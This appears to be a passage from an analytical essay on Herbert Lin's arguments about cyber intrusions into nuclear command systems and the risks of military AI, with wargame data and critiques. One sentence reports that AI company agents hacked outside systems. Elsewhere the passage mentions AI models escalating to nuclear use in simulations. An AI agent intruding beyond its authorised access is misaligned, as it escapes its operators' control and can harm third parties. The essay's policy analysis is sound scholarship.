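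American leaders see that they are losing their ability to detect a nuclear attack and might infer that China wants to blind them before launching one. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning", and notes that the 2018 US nuclear policy explicitly kept open the option of using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. The United States would be more likely to start with nuclear threats or a higher alert level, but China could easily see either as unprovoked because it thought it had attacked a conventional target. A third country could cause the same problem by getting into the satellite's control network during the war, because the United States would probably blame China.

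The satellite case is harder to solve than the spying case. If Russia could somehow prove that its hackers were only spying, most of the alarm might go away. But even if China proved that its aims were purely conventional, the broken satellite would still leave the United States less able to detect a nuclear attack from anyone.

### Why there may be no time to check

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Land-based missiles sit in silos whose locations an adversary knows, so a president who waits may lose them. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. Detecting it, assessing the warning and transmitting an order use up much of that time, so the president may have only a few minutes to decide.

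Under launch on warning, leaders would have to decide long before investigators could discover that hackers had corrupted the warning data. Lin observes that waiting often helps in such cases, because more information may arrive and expose the error. Past false alarms did not lead to war, but Lin told the Hoover Institution that this was partly luck.

He also argues that the less likely a real attack is, the more a government should worry about a cyber failure. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a real attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance in a given year and a convincing false alarm had a 1 in 1,000 chance, about ten alarms in eleven would be false. If better relations made a real attack ten times less likely, about 100 alarms in 101 would be false. A crisis makes a real attack more likely, but it also gives other states more reason to break into the system that produces the alarms.

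Lin therefore suggests that giving up launch on warning, or giving up land-based missiles, could reduce the danger. He accepts that abandoning launch on warning would make American threats of retaliation somewhat less credible. The United States would still have its submarines, which do not have to fire quickly to survive.

### Lin's remedies and what they cost

Lin told the Hoover Institution that nobody knows how to deter cyber attacks on nuclear systems. Most of his remedies are instead meant to make an intrusion less damaging or easier to interpret.

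The most ambitious proposal is to reduce entanglement. Fewer systems would serve both nuclear and non-nuclear missions, and commanders would have to ask for fewer features. The military would lose some useful capabilities and have to pay for separate equipment, though it combined the systems partly to save money. It has been moving in the opposite direction. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described NC3 as intertwined with a planned network connecting sensors and weapons across all the armed services. Lin wants US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, to control more of the money for NC3, because otherwise the individual services will buy what suits their mostly non-nuclear work.

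He would also require war plans to include impact statements, which assess whether an adversary might mistake a planned attack on its conventional forces for an attack on its nuclear forces. Similar statements would cover how failures in American systems might affect nuclear decisions on both sides. The statements would cost little, but commanders might have to give up some valuable targets. Planners would also have to predict how foreign leaders will think in a crisis. Acton doubts that the people who plan cyber operations are trained for that, and would bring in intelligence analysts who study those leaders.

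An independent backup would provide only the most essential functions of NC3 if the main system failed. Deciding which functions are essential would take dozens or hundreds of judgments. Lin suggests, for example, that a minimal backup might not let bomber crews report the damage they see or receive new targets in flight. It should keep the sensors that prevent a warhead from exploding before it has been through the physical conditions of a real delivery.

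He would also run the old and new versions of NC3 side by side for years and compare their outputs. Engineers have spent decades finding and fixing the old system's faults, and no new system can match that record, since "it takes 3 decades to develop 30 years of operational experience". In a shorter version of the talk, Lin says this would require more people and more money but is worth the expense.

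Finally, adversaries need reliable ways to talk during a crisis. Their equipment would have to work together, although neither side designed it to, and it might have to survive nuclear explosions. Leaders may also be reluctant to transmit if the signal could reveal their location. A working line would let Russia explain what its hackers were doing, but American leaders would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

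### How Acton's account differs

Lin credits Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with working out the danger of attacks on dual-use systems. Both think a state could mistakenly believe that its nuclear forces are under attack. Acton adds several ways this could happen. For example, malware aimed at a conventional network might accidentally spread to a nuclear one. Even without an intrusion, a state that greatly fears its rival's hackers might blame them for the failure of a worn-out component.

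Acton also shows that an intrusion may be dangerous even when the victim correctly identifies it as espionage. China and Russia rely partly on mobile missiles, which survive because an enemy can't find them. If Chinese officials discover American spies in their command networks, they may be quite sure that the spies are only collecting information but still fear that they will learn where the missiles are. They might then feel pressure to use the missiles before losing them. Acton thinks the United States is less prone to this fear because it is more confident that its forces would survive, so an intrusion there is more likely to alarm it as a sign of a coming nuclear strike. Lin's scenarios mostly make the United States the victim, but Acton's argument suggests that American spying on China may be at least as dangerous.

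Lin therefore concentrates on how the United States should build its own systems, with impact statements as the main exception, while Acton puts more weight on restraint by the intruder. Acton wants the president personally to approve any American cyber operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or command systems. He would also like states to agree not to conduct such operations, though he admits that dual-use systems would make it hard to define what was off limits. Such an agreement would rule out reassuring spying as well as the threatening kind.

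### How much of this is speculation?

Lin calls his scenarios hypothetical, and there is no public record of a nuclear crisis in which one side discovered that the other had penetrated its NC3. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that far too much of the writing on this subject depends on "unfounded hypotheses" about what hackers can do and how leaders would respond. This is a fair criticism of Lin's scenarios, because he has good evidence that American weapons had serious vulnerabilities but much less about what a president would do on learning of an intrusion.

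Schneider, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, argues that the danger depends on how a network is built. An attacker can be confident of seriously damaging a network that relies on a few large hubs, but not one that spreads its work across many small nodes with several routes between them. She agrees with Lin that entanglement makes inadvertent escalation more likely. But separating nuclear from conventional networks also lets an attacker know exactly which network it is hitting, a drawback Lin does not discuss. If the separate nuclear network depends on a few hubs, that knowledge could make a deliberate first strike more tempting.

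In her view, the design that best resists cyber attack is both separate and spread out, but also the least efficient and most expensive. This is in tension with Lin's preference for simplicity, since a network with many nodes and routes is usually more complex. His independent backup is probably the best compromise, because it adds another route but is itself simple.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

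The best experimental evidence comes from a wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer describe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 71 percent of the players were American, and 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirs up an uprising and claims a border region. In the second, it invades and is considering using nuclear weapons first.

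The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon, or exploit, that would probably cut off the neighbor's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that the neighbor had the same weapon against them. This produced four groups:

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
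| An exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only nine of 97 did in the second. With numbers that small, the gap between 21 and 11 percent may not mean much, but all nine teams had an exploit. Teams also seemed to have great faith in these exploits, since just over 30 percent of those without one still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

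Teams that knew they were vulnerable mostly became more cautious, often because they doubted their own nuclear weapons would work. This weakens the idea that leaders who fear for their command systems will rush to use nuclear weapons, the pressure Acton describes and the worst outcome in Lin's spying scenario. It also supports Lin's other concern, since a state that doubts its weapons will work has already lost some of its ability to deter.

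Some vulnerable teams chose a more dangerous solution and either gave launch authority to lower-level commanders or automated it. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbor successfully attacked its command system. Under that order, an attack on a dual-use satellite could start a nuclear war even if no leader misread it.

The results better fit another of Lin's scenarios, taken from the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, in which a state secretly gains access to its rival's nuclear systems. The state becomes bolder because it thinks it has the upper hand, while the rival, unaware of this, sees no reason to back down. In the wargame's second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbor's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyber attack on its command system. Many players thought such an attack was less escalatory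 than the alternatives because it was covert.

In Lin's spying scenario, the Russians inside American NC3 mean no harm. In the wargame, though, most teams that could attack the other side's nuclear command did so once the crisis became severe, so American leaders who assumed the worst about an intruder might often be right.

The game did not test how players would interpret an unexplained intrusion or work out who was behind it, because the researchers told them about any exploit or vulnerability. It also included no failed dual-use satellite, no warning that a team had to verify within minutes, and no live opponent who could misread a team's moves. The researchers deliberately made the exploit a worst case, and they consider one that powerful unlikely unless a state's nuclear command, control and communications are highly centralized. Lin's central claim, that two governments could reach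 opposite conclusions about the same intrusion, therefore still rests mainly on argument.

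## How Lin extends the argument to military AI

Most real proposals for using AI in nuclear forces fall somewhere between letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, which Lin (2025) writes that nobody has seriously proposed, and letting nuclear staff use auto-complete when they write reports, which he says nobody minds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he calls the common image of someone giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature. Part of his concern about the proposals in between comes directly from his cyber work: a system with no role in nuclear command can still push a conventional war toward nuclear use.

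### An AI with permission to attack satellites

Lin thinks a nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start without one. He therefore imagines a future war in which one side lets an AI launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that help the enemy aim its conventional weapons. The AI disables a satellite that the enemy also uses for its nuclear forces, so the enemy's leaders may see a strategic threat. They may see one even though the AI has no connection to anyone's nuclear command and the side that used it has kept every promise to leave nuclear launches to humans.

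This scenario repeats the dual-use satellite case from Lin's cyber work with a different attacker, and a human commander could make the same mistake. Lin does not explain what the AI adds to the risk. One plausible answer is that it removes a chance to stop the attack. His earlier remedy, the impact statement, requires planners to consider how an adversary might interpret an attack. If an AI has standing permission to attack, its designers must consider this in advance, for crises they may not foresee.

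Lin's second example uses a real system, Aegis, the US Navy's highly automated system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. It appears in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin 2025), his slides for a November 2025 talk to Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. In 2008, an Aegis ship fired an SM-3 interceptor at a satellite. The Navy had changed the software and added instruments but had not modified the missile. Lockheed Martin is now integrating AI into Aegis. Lin finds it easy to imagine a Chinese early-warning satellite detecting an AI-driven SM-3 launch, and China concluding that the United States is attacking satellites.

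China could mistake the ship's interceptor for an anti-satellite weapon even if the AI was defending the ship from a missile as designed. It could make the same mistake if a sailor had ordered the launch, since the rocket would look the same from orbit. The misunderstanding might also be brief, because it would soon be clear whether the interceptor had hit a satellite. AI makes the case worse mainly if it fires so quickly that no American officer has time to hold back or warn China. Lin notes that the United States has made no political commitment to keep a human in the loop for anti-satellite operations.

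John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, shares Lin's concern about systems outside nuclear command. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making. He thinks AI is almost certain to be used in neighboring systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional weapons. An error could spread between systems, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information they received.

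Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is less reassuring if Lin and Shanahan are right that the danger does not come mostly from AI inside nuclear command, because the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest in the areas that worry them.

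Shanahan also warns about AI agents, which can act across networks without direct human intervention. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. By inference from Lin's categories, a similar unintended intrusion into a military network could cause accidental escalation, and the victim would be trying to work out a government's intent when no government had intended the intrusion.

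### The 1979 training tape

In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working American nuclear command computer and set off a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI responsible for combining all the early-warning sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains the data that sensors would produce in a real attack, so even an AI that was better at recognizing attacks would have reported one. To identify the false alarm, someone had to look beyond the sensor data. If leaders trusted the AI, its report might have made them more confident that the attack was real.

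If a misloaded tape and a real attack would produce identical data, seeing the data does not change how likely one is relative to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misloaded tape is ten times as likely as an attack on a given day. It is still ten times as likely after the screens show missiles, so the chance of a real attack is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. An AI could in principle report that figure, but only if its designers had thought of misloaded tapes and estimated how often they occur, and Lin calls the 1979 mistake inexplicable.

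His conclusion therefore holds for a system that has only the combined data and assumes the data are live. It is much weaker if the system has other information. The tape was in a command computer, so the satellites and radars were not detecting an attack. Suppose the AI also had a direct line to each radar station, and that the stations would report no attack in 99 percent of false alarms but in only 5 percent of real attacks. If they reported no attack, the odds of a false alarm would rise from 10 to 1 to about 200 to 1.

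Lin goes further in his slides than in his article, stating that only knowledge from outside the nuclear command system could reveal the tape. That seems too strong, since the radars are part of the warning system. Even a log of which tapes were loaded might have been enough, without AI. Agahi (2026) suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. Lin accepts that it could help resolve conflicting signals faster.

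Other outside information is less useful. Political calm proves little, because a surprise attack might begin on a calm day. News reports and videos can be fake, a problem Lin examines in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, March 2026). He argues that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let people with little expertise produce false or provocative material in enormous volumes, so more people could corrupt the information that leaders depend on. This also makes catalytic escalation easier, because a third party might make one nuclear state fear another without breaking into either one's networks.

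Lin again relies on hypothetical cases. The Bulletin's newsletter lists them as a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) defends their plausibility by citing Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation campaign of October 2022. The campaign shows that disinformation can be dangerous between nuclear powers, but because it came before ChatGPT, it is weak evidence of what language models add to that danger.

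### Why Lin wants more than a human in the loop

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar promises, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stressed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin welcomes these statements but thinks they commit governments to too little.

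Lin imagines a fully automated chain that runs from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the president. The president makes the decision, so there is technically a human in the loop. But the president has only the information the AI provides, and so has little basis for judging whether to believe it. The American promise also covers "informing" the decision, which might rule out such a chain, but Lin says nobody has made clear whether the loop includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets.

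People also tend to defer to computers, which is known as automation bias. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested something close to this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They gave participants hard questions, designed so that the AI's advice was wrong, and let them decline to answer. When people had access to the AI, they almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors helped, but people with the AI were still much less willing to decline than people without it.

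These were not military officers, and real AI advice is not always wrong. But the finding is relevant to false alarms, where the best response may be to admit that nobody knows yet.

An AI error nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran, according to a CNN report that cites four people familiar with the episode and is summarized in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The case involved two nuclear powers, though not nuclear command. An American military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing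 to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

Humans were involved throughout this loop. The first passed the error on, and the report's familiar format made it look like ordinary intelligence. Others caught it because they had evidence to check and enough time to do so. The president in Lin's automated chain would have no such evidence and, under launch on warning, only minutes. It is much less clear that boarding the ship would have led to war, although one of CNN's sources thought it nearly did.

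Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". He admits that they have no firm definitions, and SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that academics still debate the first one. But Lin argues that the phrases at least make governments discuss what the humans are there to do. He wants those humans to bring wisdom, compassion and mercy to the decision, and thinks people who do not fear nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make that decision.

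The new phrase is a modest improvement, because a government could adopt it and change nothing. Lin's example suggests the more concrete rule that leaders should always have some information that has not passed through the AI. Shanahan proposes another rule, which would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

Lin's most recent work is about the leaders themselves, and he wrote it with Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could contribute to nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. If they are right, a president could have several independent sources of information and still struggle to use them.

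Lin's statement that nobody seriously proposes automated launch may also need qualifying. In the August 2026 podcast *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) discuss how automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible. An adversary might hope that a president would hesitate, but could not expect a machine to. This is an argument about incentives, not a government's plan. Still, some teams in the wargame on hacked nuclear command chose automation.

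### Why he expects no verifiable treaty

A government can restrain its own use of AI but has much less influence over a rival's. Lin's example is missile submarines, which depend on staying hidden. If a rival used AI and better sensors to find them, it might be tempted to destroy them all at once. Both sides would be safer if neither had this ability, so a treaty seems attractive.

Lin thinks verification would be the main obstacle. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but most AI development happens indoors and for civilian purposes. Inspectors would have to see the code actually running, and a cheating state could fairly easily disguise what it was for. Each side would also have to give up abilities that might be useful elsewhere. Lin adds in his slides that Russia and the West disagree about what counts as AI.

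Shanahan also considers formal agreements unlikely in the near term, though he, Scharre and Depp value the Biden–Xi statement as a first step. Lin does not really disagree, since he lists commitments in principle among the things states may still achieve.

Lin also suggests limiting other weapons in ways that give leaders more time, so that they have less reason to rely on AI. He mentions bans on anti-satellite weapons, on weapons that strike the ground from space, and on submarine-launched missiles that arrive sooner because they fly unusually low. A ban on attacking satellites would also directly address his AI satellite scenario.

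But in Lin's Aegis example, the Navy turned a missile-defense interceptor into an anti-satellite weapon largely by changing its software, which an inspector counting missiles would not notice. A ban on testing or using such weapons would be much easier to verify than a ban on having them.

### Six questions to ask about each use

Lin thinks a narrow set of uses of AI in nuclear forces is potentially catastrophic, but that many others are harmless or helpful. AI could, for example, predict when missile parts will fail, or plan a cruise missile's route well before any conflict. It could also help keep the wrong people away from nuclear weapons. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with these weapons for problems such as debt, drug misuse and security violations, and AI could flag items for a human to review. AI could also check a person's identity at the door from the way they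 walk.

Lin offers six criteria for judging whether a use of AI is less risky. His slides apply them to the main functions of nuclear command. Force management includes maintaining, moving and securing the weapons, and decision-making includes the assessments and consultations about whether to use the weapons.

| Lin's criterion | Force management | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes are relatively low | Yes | No |
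| Businesses are doing something similar | Yes | Yes, but |
| Humans have time to review the output | Yes | No |
| People can check the output against the facts | Yes | No |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | No |
| Something can limit the worst consequences of failure | Yes | No |

If an AI wrongly predicts that a pump on a missile will fail next month, technicians may replace a good pump. Commercial companies use similar tools, and the technicians have weeks to inspect the pump and can return to their old maintenance schedule if the AI proves unreliable. If an AI advises the president that an attack is under way and that the enemy means to destroy the country's missiles, the president has only minutes to decide, nobody can check the enemy's intent, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Businesses also use AI to support decisions, but none of those decisions is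 much like this one.

The contrast is persuasive, but "force management" is too broad for a single answer. Lin's category includes the safety and security of nuclear weapons, where a mistake could be very serious. Even the maintenance AI could do real harm if it missed the same fault in every missile. Screening people also fits his fourth criterion poorly, because a person's reliability is partly a matter of judgment. That may be why he leaves the final review to humans. He calls the table a strawman and says the checklist should start a discussion.

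Lin wants to assess AI one function at a time, but Shanahan worries about errors that build up as one system's output feeds into another. A combination of systems might fail Lin's test even if each system passes it. Lin partly anticipates this when he says that nobody can isolate nuclear command from AI failures elsewhere, but his checklist includes no question about what other systems will do with the AI's output.

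### Using AI to predict an adversary

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants to use AI models to estimate how an adversary might react, a task Lin considers especially hard. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) agrees that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In his example, the United States is considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan. The model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

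Peters addresses the same problem as Lin's impact statements. He is right that the fair comparison is with human planners, who may also be bad at predicting a rival's reaction. But there is no good way to check whether the model's 2 percent estimate should be 0.2 percent or 10 percent, because that would require data from many conflicts in which the United States bombed Hainan.

The model would also depend on planners' assumptions about Chinese aims. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them with the authority of objective analysis.

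Peters himself cites a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. Human teams in the wargame on hacked nuclear command rarely used them. The games were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason to check whether models behave like the leaders they are meant to represent.

The King's College study also included a version of Lin's central problem. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, quotes its explanation that the game sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. The opponent saw the action but could not tell it was an accident.

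Lin's criteria allow a limited version of Peters's idea. In peacetime, planners could use a model to find possible Chinese reactions they had overlooked, and they would have time to debate them. Lin doubts that AI will give leaders more confidence about an adversary's intent, and a precise percentage during a crisis might give them unwarranted confidence.

### What machine learning can explain

Lin's caution rests partly on claims about machine learning, in which a computer learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In 2025 he wrote that humans generally cannot understand the internal operations of advanced systems. By December 2026 full understanding was still out of reach, but researchers could learn more from inside a model than he suggested. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that a complete account of a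 model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but he also reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitoring its models, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defense.

He also wrote that machine learning can never explain why a conclusion is true without help from other techniques, and that it only reorganizes what people already know. The second claim now looks wrong, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs were implicit in the axioms only in the sense that every human mathematician's proof is.

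Most of Lin's nuclear argument still holds after these corrections. Unlike a mathematician checking a proof line by line, a president cannot verify an adversary's intentions in the few minutes before missiles land. Even an AI with fully transparent reasoning would have mistaken the 1979 tape for a real attack if it had no other information.
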